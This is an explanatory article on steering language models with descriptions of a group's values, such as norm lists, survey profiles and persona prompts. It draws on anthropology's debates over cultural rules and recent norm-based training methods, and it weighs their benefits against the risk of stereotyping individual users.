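# Using descriptions of group values to steer AI: methods, benefits and the risk of stereotyping

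## Why an AI would be given a description of a group's values

A descriptive model of group values is an explicit account of what the members of a group actually value or approve of. It can consist of rules, numbers or prose, such as a list of a country's customs or a table of survey results. Researchers and companies give these accounts to AI systems to steer them, meaning to shift their outputs toward a chosen target. People with very different values use the same few chatbots, which tend to give everyone answers that reflect a narrow range of values, and steering is meant to address this. However, an account of a group can also lead a system to treat every member as if they held the group's average values.

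*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put requests for advice to three chatbots. In one, the user has a career opportunity in another country but is the eldest child of ageing parents who are visibly struggling. The younger siblings cannot manage alone, and the extended family believes the eldest must stay. In one version of the test, the only cultural hint was an added sentence, "I am from", with the name of a country. Across ten dilemmas of this sort, that sentence moved the advice toward family and community, as scored by two other AI models. The shift was clear for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but uncertain for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the confidence interval included zero. The measurement is rough because the baseline without a country name covered only the United States, and the scoring models knew which country each user came from, so their assumptions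 about that country may have affected the scores.

When a model is given only a country's name, it has to fill in what the name implies. A developer who wants control over this can describe the group's values directly. If the developer adds a norm list with the entry "An eldest child looks after ageing parents," the model will probably start from that duty and suggest ways to meet it, such as a delayed start or a paid carer.

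A survey summary can show disagreement within a group. The World Values Survey (2024), a long-running series of national surveys, includes an item on whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent. In its 2019 data for Taiwan, about 75% of respondents agree and 13% disagree. A model given those figures can warn the user that most people around them will expect them to stay, but that some will not. A persona prompt instead instructs the model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as a retired teacher in Taipei. The model then explains what she would do, which can hide the disagreement in the survey because one person usually holds one opinion.

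Developers of cultural tests treat questions about family care as an ordinary use of an assistant. *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for East and Southeast Asia, covers care of ageing relatives, family quarrels over that care, and the expense and strain of providing it.

### How a description gets into a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random from a set of probable continuations, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

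The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. It includes the user's question and often text the user never sees, such as the developer's standing instructions or passages retrieved from a database. A description of a group's values affects the model only while it is in the prompt, and a developer can replace it in seconds. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, such as a group's answers to survey questions. It changes the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions, so the effect remains when the prompt is gone. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) class fine-tuning as the heavyweight option for users who want to shape a model in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, and mention personal memory stores and community knowledge banks as other ways to tailor it.

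### Description, prescription and instruction

"Most members approve of X" is a description, "X is right" is a prescription, and "act on X" is an instruction. A survey can show that the description is false but not that the prescription is, and an instruction is neither true nor false. The description does not justify the prescription or the instruction without a further reason.

It is easy to see why someone would follow a description of etiquette. *NormAd* (2024) draws on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational reference, for etiquette norms from 75 countries on matters such as dining and home visits. A guest who learns what hosts expect at dinner generally wants to comply out of politeness.

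*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) contains a list of points about China for grading chatbot answers to children. One entry begins by stating that filial piety, meaning respect and duty toward parents, is important in family relationships. It then directs graders to penalize answers that coach a child to defy or directly confront parents, without explaining how this follows from the first statement. The importance of filial piety does not by itself determine what a child in trouble should be told. An entry on LGBTQ questions is better justified. It rules out advice to come out on the ground that doing so may have real social consequences, which is a claim about the child's welfare that a reader can check or dispute.

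Some builders of norm collections have tried to keep descriptions of norms from being used as advice. *NormBank* (2023) is a norm base, a collection of about 169,000 statements about what people expect in given situations. It comes with a warning that its norms are descriptive and should not be used for prescriptive advice or personal guidance. Newer projects aim to use norms to give such advice. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a model generates norms for a user's situation, and the evaluation covers replies to first-person requests for cultural advice.

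### Groups and their members

A group here is any set of people picked out by a shared attribute. Country, age and religion are the usual choices, mostly because surveys record them, but they are not always the most informative. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, clustered people by the values their earlier judgments implied and found these clusters far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size.

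A value is something a person considers important across many situations, such as loyalty to family or independence. A norm is a shared expectation about what to do in a particular kind of situation, which people enforce through approval or disapproval. The two can differ. In *Formal long-term care, individualisation and filial responsibility*, Kääriäinen, Tanskanen and Danielsbacka (2024) distinguish children's obligation to help, enforced by others' disapproval, from a desire to help that grows out of affection. They also caution that agreement with a general duty of care may not show whether a respondent is ready to provide care.

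Within-group variance is how much members of a group differ from each other on a measured value. Answers about the duty to care for parents show why it matters. The table compares Taiwanese answers with those from China (World Values Survey, 2023) and Mongolia (World Values Survey, 2024). The percentages are unweighted shares of respondents, so they are not estimates for the whole population.

| Children have a duty to care for an ill parent | China, 2018 | Taiwan, 2019 | Mongolia, 2019–2021 |
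|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 62% | 21% | 19% |
| Agree | 36% | 53% | 41% |
| Neither | 1% | 13% | 21% |
| Disagree | 1% | 12% | 15% |
| Disagree strongly | 0% | 1% | 4% |

"Most people agree" is true in all three columns, even though almost every respondent in China agrees and two in five in Mongolia do not.

Europe looks more like Mongolia than China. Kääriäinen and colleagues analysed 34,091 answers from 21 EU countries to a similar statement about long-term care, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). National averages ranged from 2.59 in Finland to 4.19 in Croatia, but differences between countries accounted for only about 21% of the total variance, with the rest due to differences among people in the same country.

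Stereotyping is applying a general picture of a group to a member without regard to evidence about that member. If the eldest child writes that she and her parents have already agreed on the move, and the model still urges her to stay because people from her country put family first, the model is stereotyping her. Essentialism is the belief that a group has an underlying nature that fixes what its members are like. The European figures suggest that the sense of duty is not fixed in this way. It was weakest where formal care services were good, and the availability and quality of those services accounted for about 71% of the variance between countries. Traditions may also shape the services, as Kääriäinen and colleagues acknowledge, so a single survey cannot show which came first.

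### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Much of the usual training fits a model to an average of human preferences. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three forms of it, which researchers have widely adopted.

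Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model responds to a question x with the whole set of reasonable answers, W(x). An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The eldest child would get the case for staying, the case for going and probably some arrangements in between. The prompt doesn't include a group description, but somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly leads to false balance. Sorensen and colleagues propose surveying a population as one method.

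Steerable pluralism means that when a model is given a question and an attribute, its answer faithfully reflects that attribute. If the attribute is a group, the model needs some account of the group, which the developer may write or the model may have learned in training. The attribute may instead be a school of philosophy or a single value. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes risk stereotyping and "flattening", which means showing people as more alike than they are.

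Distributional pluralism always needs a group. For a given question, the model must be as likely to give each answer as the reference population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, P_H is the corresponding share among humans, and g is the reference group. Asked the Taiwanese survey question a hundred times, such a model would agree about 75 times. That is what a researcher wants when piloting a survey. It makes little sense for the eldest child, since two users with the same problem would get opposite advice by lottery.

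The choice of g matters. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case of two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences is wrong about both but still matches the combined population's 50%. They also point out that members of one group can differ substantially, and that a demographic label can change its meaning from one survey or social setting to another. They therefore defend group labels mainly as tools for defining and checking a reference population, and advise against assuming that a group has one canonical viewpoint. In their review, they sorted 29 studies by form and by reference group, counting some more than once. Of the 38 resulting entries, 31 concern a country, a region or a subgroup, and all 31 are about steering or matching a distribution.

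### People vary more than models do

The case for giving an AI a description of a group's values rests on a mismatch between users and models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this mismatch in the Community Alignment study, reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60 and picked the best of four replies to each. One reply was the ordinary output of a Llama model. The researchers curated the other three so that two were at opposite ends of a value dimension and the third was balanced.

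Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. For example, if a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one reply might mention the support of faith and another only time and healing. People scored 1 for choosing the secular or self-expressive reply, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the one at the opposite pole, and each person's position was the average of their scores. Then 21 language models answered the same requests freely, and another model, GPT-4o, placed their replies on the same scale.

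In every country, people's positions centred on "balanced" and spread well into all four quadrants, but almost all of the models' English replies fell into the secular and self-expressive quadrant. Zhang and colleagues report that the models align with 41% of human preference scores, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The figure does not measure how many people were happy with the replies. The models leaned less toward secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

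Some of the spread among people may be noise, because about 14 of each person's 20 requests would have related to either dimension, while each model's score was an average over the whole set. Such noise does not explain why 21 models from different developers scored toward the same end of each dimension.

The models could write the other kinds of reply. Under ordinary sampling, 15% of four-reply sets, on average, included a traditional reply. When the researchers asked for four responses at once that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60%, and the share of sets that included a reply expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. The narrowness is therefore largely default behaviour, which steering can change. Zhang and colleagues used the same method to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons between replies.

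The study is a weaker argument for national descriptions than it may seem. If French users fall in all four quadrants, a model that moves from its default to the French average will still not match the values of a great many of them.

### Forecasting a group, speaking as a member, adapting to a user

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks that a description of a group can serve, using a question about driving as an example. In forecasting, the model predicts how a person from a stated group would answer, and the example prompt asks whether a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive. In a persona prompt, the model plays that woman and is asked whether it is old enough. In personalization, the woman is the user, the model has information about her in a user profile, and she asks whether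 she is old enough. The reply should be the same in all three cases because the question is factual.

On a question of values, the replies can reasonably differ because success means something different in each task. A forecast of what people in Taiwan think about the duty to parents can be checked against the survey. A persona is harder to judge, because the model could be meant to play one of the 75% or one of the 13%. The wording of the prompt adds further variation. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common types of persona prompt, which may open with "You are a" or "Think of a", or take the form of an interview, and may state a trait outright or hint at it with a name like Ms. Garcia.

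When the eldest child is the user, the survey is no longer the standard, because she asked what she should do, and even a perfect forecast of her compatriots' opinions could be bad advice for her. Wedgwood and colleagues leave open how far a model should adapt when the user's country merely appears in the prompt, since the user has not asked for a tailored answer. Often the model does not know the country. For a group of such test questions in *NORMCRAFT*, the model is prompted to give conditional possibilities, with norms that depend on where the user is.

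## Writing a community's values as rules

American anthropologists were writing cultures down as rules decades before anyone did so to steer a chatbot. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of them treated culture as a code that members carry in their heads and that an outsider can work out. The programme took its definition from Ward Goodenough, who did fieldwork on Truk (now Chuuk), a group of Pacific islands. In 1957 he defined a society's culture as whatever a person has to know or believe to act in ways its members accept. This definition makes a description of a culture testable, because an outsider who learned the rules from a good one should be able to behave acceptably.

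Frake, Cole and colleagues (1977), in *A Conversation on Cognitive Anthropology with Charles O. Frake*, trace the idea to linguistics. A linguist studying an unfamiliar language has to learn from its speakers which differences in sound matter. Charles Frake and other students at Yale wanted to learn in the same way how people classify plants, relatives and religious occasions. Appell (1973), in *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism*, quotes Frake's definition of the code they were looking for: "a set of rules for the socially appropriate construction and interpretation of messages". Messages here include acts and objects as well as speech.

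Goodenough insisted on insiders' categories for a practical reason. He and another anthropologist, Fischer, both took household censuses on Truk, but their classifications of where married couples lived differed significantly. Goodenough blamed the standard categories of comparative anthropology, which the couples did not use when they chose a home. Anthropologists call insiders' distinctions "emic" and observers' distinctions "etic", words that the linguist Kenneth Pike took from "phonemic" and "phonetic". Harris (1976), in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, defines them by method. A researcher produces an emic account by talking with people to learn how they organise a subject in their minds, and can produce an etic one by recording behaviour without asking what it means.

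The members of a group may not share one code. Appell notes that Goodenough himself came to doubt that they do. More than one valid model could fit the same kinship terms, and by 1967 he thought that people do not necessarily share a common view and may only have the illusion that they do. A set of rules can therefore match how a community talks without matching what any particular member thinks.

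### From interviews to a decision tree

Christina Gladwin's short 1989 book, *Ethnographic Decision Tree Modeling*, turned the approach into a procedure for studying one choice at a time. According to *Readings :: Ethnographic Decision Tree Modeling* (Spinuzzi, 2021), the researcher gets the criteria for a decision from the people who make it, then combines them into a tree, a flowchart or a set of if-then rules.

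Suppose the choice is whether to take a job abroad while one's parents are ageing. The researcher first interviews people who have faced it and asks what they did, why, and what would have changed their minds. From the transcripts she extracts criteria, such as whether the parents can manage alone and whether someone else could look after them. She then orders these as yes-or-no questions:

1. Can the parents manage alone? If yes, go. If no, continue.
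2. Could a sibling or a paid carer look after them? If no, stay. If yes, continue.
3. Do the parents accept that arrangement? If yes, go. If no, stay.

Finally, she takes the tree to people she has not interviewed, records their circumstances and choices, and counts how often the tree predicts their choices correctly. Ryan and Bernard's *Ethnographic Decision Models* describes the method as exploratory model building followed by validation, usually on small samples.

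A tree like this one has an advantage over a plain list of norms because it predicts that members will act differently without assuming that they hold different values. The norm "An eldest child looks after ageing parents" predicts the same choice for everyone. With the tree, two people can follow the same rules and one may still move to another continent because she has a sister living near her parents.

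Bauer and Wright (1996), in *Integrating qualitative and quantitative methods to model infant feeding behavior*, used the method to study how Navajo mothers choose between breastfeeding and formula. They built a tree from ethnographic interviews and compared it with the first feeding decisions of 250 women who had just given birth. They revised the tree using its errors and a statistical analysis of the factors associated with each choice. The final version correctly predicted the choices of 96% of a new sample of 52 mothers.

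Only the result on the 52 mothers tests the tree's predictions, because Bauer and Wright had adjusted the tree to fit the first 250. The result is strong, but the sample is small, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The tree also has to predict better than someone who always guesses the most common method. If 80% of the mothers had chosen the same method, that person would be right 80% of the time without any interviews.

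A related study, Wright, Clark and Bauer's *Maternal Employment and Infant Feeding Practices among the Navajo*, shows why the test matters. Interviewees said work was incompatible with breastfeeding, but further questioning revealed other reasons for stopping. The researchers suggest that supplementary feeding, which can lead to insufficient milk, may be an important intermediate step. A rule based only on the first interviews would have overstated the role of work.

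Frake had a similar worry about decision models in general. Christina and Hugh Gladwin had modelled how fish sellers choose a market, and he wondered whether the model captured how the sellers decided or only how they justified their decisions when asked. He thought people appeal to rules to account for their actions, and did not think the rules explained those actions. Jean Lave, an anthropologist in the same conversation, suggested a third reading, that such models account for how many sellers go to each market, however the sellers decide. Accurate predictions cannot show which of the three readings is right. The difference matters to AI developers because a model of justifications may be good enough for explaining a custom to a visitor but could mislead someone who has to make the decision.

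### When informants give different rules

Gladwin's if-then rules can also run on a computer as an expert system, a program that stores rules and chains them together to reach a conclusion. Robert Benfer, an anthropologist who worked on such systems in the 1980s, wrote about individual differences in rule-based knowledge. A program needs definite rules, but informants contradict each other. The builder can keep a separate set of rules for each informant, which preserves the disagreement, but must then choose whose rules to run. Merging the sets gives one usable system, but it may not match any single person's reasoning. The builder can also look for a condition that explains the disagreement, such as the informant's age, and add it to the rules. Statistical tests of whether a group shares a view can help the builder choose among these options.

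Members of a community can disagree substantially even on a subject that outsiders describe as a single tradition. In *Cultural interpretations and intracultural variability in Navajo beliefs about breastfeeding*, Wright, Bauer and colleagues drew on interviews with 35 Navajo men and women. They warn that accounts of how a society interprets the body are often static and hide both internal diversity and change over time.

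### Rules for breaking rules

Harris (1975), in *Por que el perfecto conocimiento de todas las reglas*, the Spanish translation of an English article, attacks the whole programme of describing a community through its rules. He argues that someone could know perfectly the rules for acting like a native and still not know how natives act. Harris was a leading advocate of cultural materialism, which looks for the causes of social life in material conditions and behaviour.

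One fairly modest part of the argument is that rules have conditions, so a forecast needs facts about how often those conditions hold. One rule for Truk was that a couple lives with the husband's maternal kin if that lineage has a territory and spare land. Predicting how many couples will do so requires knowing who belongs to which lineage and how much land each lineage holds. Paul Kay, who defended the programme, accepted this point. Gladwin's method also deals with it, since the tester records each person's circumstances.

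The more serious dispute is about exceptions. Goodenough had drawn up a scale of the duties that people on Truk owe to different relatives, and a father who struck his married daughter broke six of its rules. Harris counted this as a failed prediction. Kay replied that the father had followed a rule for breaking rules. Americans have a rule against homicide with an exception for self-defence, and nobody takes a killing in self-defence as evidence that the rule does not exist. Kay thought cultural rules typically contain such exceptions, each for a narrowly defined set of occasions.

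Harris denies that rules are unclear only in narrow circumstances. He imagines a man who shoots an unarmed eight-year-old boy. Most Americans would reject a plea of self-defence, but they might disagree with each other if the man was a police officer, the boy was big for his age, the shooting happened in a dark alley in a high-crime area, and an adult beside the boy seemed to be making threatening gestures. Everyone in the dispute knows the rule and its exception for self-defence, but they disagree about whether the exception covers this case. A further rule written to settle that would have unclear cases of its own. Harris concludes that the list of exceptions never ends.

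Harris also thinks that researchers discover most exceptions only after they see someone break a rule. In a study of a parasitic infection in West Bengal, all the informants said they preferred to defecate away from other people's faeces, which they regarded as polluting. But observers found that 75% of deposits lay within three feet of earlier ones. The ethnographer then worked out six further rules that could explain this, such as staying near the house, out of sight and close to running water. Harris concludes that people select rules to fit their conduct.

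Kay's reply makes the theory untestable if the researcher may add an exception after every violation, because then nothing anyone does can count against the rules. The theory remains testable if the researcher has to state the exceptions beforehand, in terms that another observer could apply. For example, "A father may strike a married daughter when she has done X" can turn out to be false. The Navajo study met this requirement. Bauer and Wright revised their tree in response to its errors, much as Kay would revise the rule about fathers, but then they tested the revised tree on mothers who had played no part in the revision. Their result also counts against the strongest reading of Harris, because it shows that a short list can be right most of the time even when the possible exceptions are endless, at least for a choice with two options.

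Kay and Goodenough also defended the rules as predictions of what members will accept, rather than what they will do. Harris replies that members disagree about this too, so the rules alone cannot predict how many will approve of a given act. Goodenough knew that no two people on Truk had identical standards, and proposed to rely on "authorities", people whom the community recognises as knowing its standards best. Harris objects that people may comply with authorities because of their power, so compliance does not prove agreement. He cites video recordings of four New York families, in which observers coded how members responded to each other's requests. In the pair with the most coded responses, a 42-year-old and a 7-year-old, 30% of the 323 responses were compliant. A parent's account of the household rules would have been a poor guide to that home, and a norm list that relies on elders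 or officials has the same weakness, because it may present the standards of the most influential people as everyone's.

### What rules leave out

Frake thought Harris was asking the wrong question, and his best example comes from a study by John Cole and Eric Wolf of two neighbouring villages in the Italian Alps. In the German-speaking village, ideally one son inherits the whole farm. In the other, whose people speak a Romance language and identify as Italian, every child should get a share. Farmland is scarce, so if both villages always followed their rules, the German-speaking village would have a lot of starving younger sons and the other would have farms the size of "postage stamps". Frake, who admitted he was exaggerating a little, said that each village breaks its rule about half the time and both end up doing the same thing.

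Land records alone would show no difference between the Italians and the Germans. But when a family divides its land, the Italians consider this right, while the Germans consider it a regrettable necessity. An AI system with the two inheritance rules in its prompt would predict poorly what happens to a farm, but it would have a fair idea of how the family will feel about it.

Clifford Geertz went further in "Thick Description", the opening essay of *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). He borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which two boys each close an eye, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy might do it to mock the wink, and a fourth to practise in front of a mirror. The movement is the same every time, so its meaning depends on what the people involved take each other to be doing. Geertz argues that winking requires knowing certain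 rules, but that knowing them is not the same as winking. He therefore rejects Goodenough's definition and the hope of writing instructions that would let a stranger pass for a native. He thinks anthropologists should interpret particular events in enough detail for a reader to see what they meant to the people there.

Interpretations of this kind are hard to test, as Geertz recognised. If a tree predicts that a mother will breastfeed and she does not, the tree is wrong, but it is much harder to say what would show that an interpretation is wrong. A developer who gives a model a rich prose account of a community instead of rules faces the same trade-off. The prose can convey ambiguity and conflict, but the model has to infer what follows for the user, and nobody can easily check whether it did so correctly.

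### The fields of a norm entry

Databases of social norms have brought back written rules, usually with much less fieldwork behind each one. *NormBank* ties each norm to a social setting, the roles of the people in it and a cultural context. *CultureBank*, from 2024, collects descriptions of cultural practices from posts in online communities.

The fields in a norm entry determine how much information it can give a model. Here is an entry for the duty to care for parents, based on the Taiwanese survey answers from 2019.

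| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Norm | Children have a duty to care for a parent |
| Situation | The parent is ill |
| Scope | Survey respondents in Taiwan, 2019 |
| Source | World Values Survey, unweighted answers |
| Share agreeing | About 75% agree, 13% disagree, the rest neither |

If the developer leaves out the situation, the norm also covers healthy parents who just want their daughter to live nearby, which respondents did not agree to. Without the scope, a model might apply the figure to the whole region, although agreement was almost universal in China and weaker in Mongolia. Without the source, nobody can tell whether the entry came from a survey, a travel guide or another language model, or whether it is out of date.

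Dropping the last field hides the most differences within the group. Without it, "Children have a duty to care for an ill parent" reads as a fact about everyone in Taiwan, and a user who belongs to the 13% seems to be breaking her own culture's rules. A norm stated without a percentage is also easier to mistake for an instruction.

Even the complete entry does not cover the eldest child with a job offer, because the survey did not ask about siblings, careers or whether the parents had agreed to the move. Gladwin's interviews were designed to find conditions like these.

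### Turning norms into a training signal

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses collected norms to train a reward model, a program that scores each answer. Developers can then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly, so the norms don't have to be in the prompt when someone uses the chatbot.

The method starts with 1,636 norms from three existing collections, including *NormAd*. For two of the collections, a language model extracted each norm from a quiz question and its correct answer. Because such a question treats every other view as a mistake, this step leaves little room to record that only some members agree with a norm. Another model placed each norm in up to three different settings and wrote a story that makes the norm relevant without stating it. Further models tried to answer, checked whether the story revealed the norm, and revised or discarded it. This produced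 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures, and 222 of the questions became a test set called NormCompass.

Several language models then answered the questions, and an automatic evaluator that could see the relevant norm rated their answers. For any two answers to the same question x with different ratings, call the better one y⁺ and the worse one y⁻. Yuan and colleagues trained the reward model r so that it would assign a high probability to the evaluator's preference:

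P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the better answer's score rises further above the other's.

The simplest use of the finished model is to pick the best of several answers. When it chose among 16 answers to each NormCompass question, its choices had an average rating of 3.92 out of 5. Random choices averaged 3.60, and those of the best general-purpose reward model, which is more than 17 times as large, averaged 3.83. Yuan and colleagues also used the finished model's scores to train three chatbots. The table gives the chatbots' results on NormCompass and on *CultureForest*, a separate test of cultural reasoning.

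| Chatbot | NormCompass, before → after | CultureForest, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.27 → 3.69 | 56.2 → 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.71 → 3.95 | 60.1 → 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.29 → 3.02 | 39.9 → 51.8 |

The gains on NormCompass are consistent, but the same evaluator supplied the ratings for training and for the test, so the chatbots may partly have learned what that evaluator rates highly. Human raters agreed with the evaluator about as well as they agreed with each other, though. On CultureForest, the more independent test, the gain was large for the weakest chatbot, small for the next and zero for the strongest. Training also lowered the quality of answers to questions where a chatbot had already identified the norm clearly. An additional reward for grounding the answer in the right norm reduced this problem.

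In one example, a worker in Germany receives a farewell gift from colleagues, and the norm is to open a gift on receiving it. The reward model gives the higher score to advice to open it in front of the group, while general-purpose reward models score advice to thank everyone warmly and open it later in private higher. The norm is useful to a newcomer who would otherwise have guessed wrong. But training treats opening the gift in private as the wrong answer for a German office, however many Germans would be happy with it. Yuan and colleagues caution against using the data or the reward models to make assumptions about individuals based on their cultural identity.

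### Writing the norms when someone asks

*NORMCRAFT*, which followed in November 2026, leaves the chatbot unchanged and writes new norms for each question. One model, the generator, reads the question and any cultural context provided with it, then writes norms that apply. A second model, the responder, receives the norms and the question and answers the user. For example, if a user asks for advice about sunscreen, the generator can write a norm about modest dress, and the responder then includes suitable clothing in its answer.

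To train the generator, Zhang and colleagues at RMIT and Monash universities started with 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. A language model turned them into 1,290 short scenarios in which someone has yet to act, follows the norm or breaks it. The generator had to recover the norm from each scenario. The variety is meant to keep the generator from confusing what a person did with what others expect, a distinction Harris accused his opponents of neglecting.

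The main test used 483 questions from *SafeWorld*, a set of cultural queries with reference norms. Another AI model judged the answers on coverage, the share of answers with at least one claim that matches the reference, and faithfulness, the average share of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference. The generated norms raised coverage from 52.4% to 76.8% and faithfulness from 31.7% to 53.2%. On questions from *CultureBank*, coverage hardly changed (81.3% to 81.6%), but faithfulness rose from 17.2% to 28.1%.

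Most of the gain in coverage came without the special training. The generator already raised coverage on *SafeWorld* to 72.7% before it was trained. Two human raters, who did not know which system wrote each answer, scored a sample of 50 questions and found no advantage for the trained generator over an untrained one given three examples.

| System, as scored by people | Coverage | Faithfulness |
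|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Responder fine-tuned on answers | 55.0% | 36.5% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 75.0% | 47.6% |
| *NORMCRAFT* | 73.0% | 45.8% |

The difference between the last two rows is well within the margin of error. So the benefit seems to come from having the model state the relevant norms before it answers, which a developer can do with a prompt. Looking norms up did not work as well. When the researchers gave the responder the closest matches from the training norms, its coverage fell slightly on *SafeWorld* and dropped from 81.3% to about 50% or less on *CultureBank*, probably because a collection of this size often contains no relevant norm and an irrelevant one distracts the model.

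Both measures reward agreement with a reference norm, which is not the same as giving good advice. *NORMCRAFT* acknowledges that the references may omit valid alternative practices, and that agreement with them cannot show that advice suits a particular person. The generator also gives no calibrated estimate of its confidence and has no explicit way to handle conflicting norms. Of the kinds of information in the entry for Taiwan, it supplies a norm and a situation, but not a source or the share of members who agree.

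### Predicting what people find appropriate

A model that can write plausible norms without a database must have learned a good deal about them in training. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, measured this knowledge for the United States. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 American participants had rated 50 of these cases in 2023, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating of each case and took the mean of its answers.

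The model's estimates accounted for 89% of the variance in the average ratings and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants were further from the averages. Participants could only answer in whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded the model's estimates to match, it still did better than 553 of them. Without rounding, three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each did better than at least 98% of participants.

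This is good evidence that a language model can learn a country's average judgments from text, with no fieldwork and no written rules. It also bears on the dispute between Harris and Goodenough. Harris doubted that rules alone would let anyone predict how many people will accept an act. The model predicted average acceptance very well, but nobody can see what rules, if any, it used. The study did not test whether models can predict how people behave.

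The result is weaker evidence that the models understand norms better than people do, because the models estimated the average rating while the participants gave their own. If half the population rates an act 9 and the other half rates it 1, the average is 5. Every person then misses the average by 4 points, even if they all know exactly how divided the country is, while a model that answers 5 is perfectly accurate without matching anyone's rating. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a person's rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of a shared standard. They also say that future research could ask people to predict the average, which would be a fairer comparison.

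Ratings of the same case varied a lot. The typical standard error was 0.32 with about 40 ratings per case, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points on the ten-point scale. An average person's rating will therefore be around a point and a half from the mean, so a model can come closer without unusual insight. Some of the spread is probably carelessness or different readings of the question, but some of it must be real disagreement, and an estimate of the average does not measure that disagreement.

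The models also made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. It rated reading in church at 2.73 against a human average of 6.43, perhaps because its rating reflected reading a novel, while participants were thinking of a hymn book. Different models' errors were positively correlated (0.29 to 0.60), so a developer who checks one model's account of a norm against another's will miss some of the mistakes they share. These findings concern only the United States, and Strimling and colleagues note that the models may do worse on culturally distant societies. Written descriptions may also help models most with those societies.

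## Estimating a group's values from surveys

In a values survey, thousands of people give their own views, whereas an anthropologist may ask a few informants what their community expects. Most of the national figures that developers use to steer or test language models come from the World Values Survey. For its seventh wave, interviewers put 259 core questions to random samples of adults in 66 countries, using each country's official languages, according to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024). An eighth wave began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. A profile built on the seventh wave uses answers that are now three to eight years old.

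The simplest profile is a list of percentages. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) gives a country one number per question, the share of respondents who answer affirmatively, weighted so the sample resembles the population. For the Taiwanese answers about caring for an ill parent, this share would be about 0.75.

This number doesn't measure how strongly people feel, and it groups people who disagree with people who have no view. A list of such numbers also leaves out which answers go together. Suppose half of a country is religious and half accepts a duty to care for parents. The profile would be 0.5 and 0.5 whether these are the same people or only the non-religious accept the duty. A model told that a user is religious could not infer from the profile whether she is likely to accept the duty.

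### Schwartz, Hofstede and the Inglehart–Welzel map

A value is more general than an answer to one question, so researchers usually combine the answers to several questions into a score. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people in all cultures recognise ten basic values, including tradition, security, benevolence, power and self-direction. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. The European Social Survey measures these values with short portraits of people, such as one who tries to follow the customs of her family or religion. Respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them.

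Some people say "very much like me" to almost everything. To correct for this, researchers take each person's average rating across all the portraits and subtract it from their rating for each value. Someone who rates tradition 5 and averages 4.5 scores +0.5, while someone who rates it 4 and averages 3 scores +1, because tradition matters more to her relative to her other values. A country's score is the mean of these individual scores. Opposite views can cancel out, so a country split between people who favor tradition and people who favor self-direction may score 0 on both, as if its people had no strong views on either.

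Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, worked with surveys that IBM gave its employees between 1967 and 1973. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980) he scored 40 countries on four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance, individualism and masculinity. He later added two more. The formula for power distance shows how these scores work:

power distance = 135 − 25a + b − c

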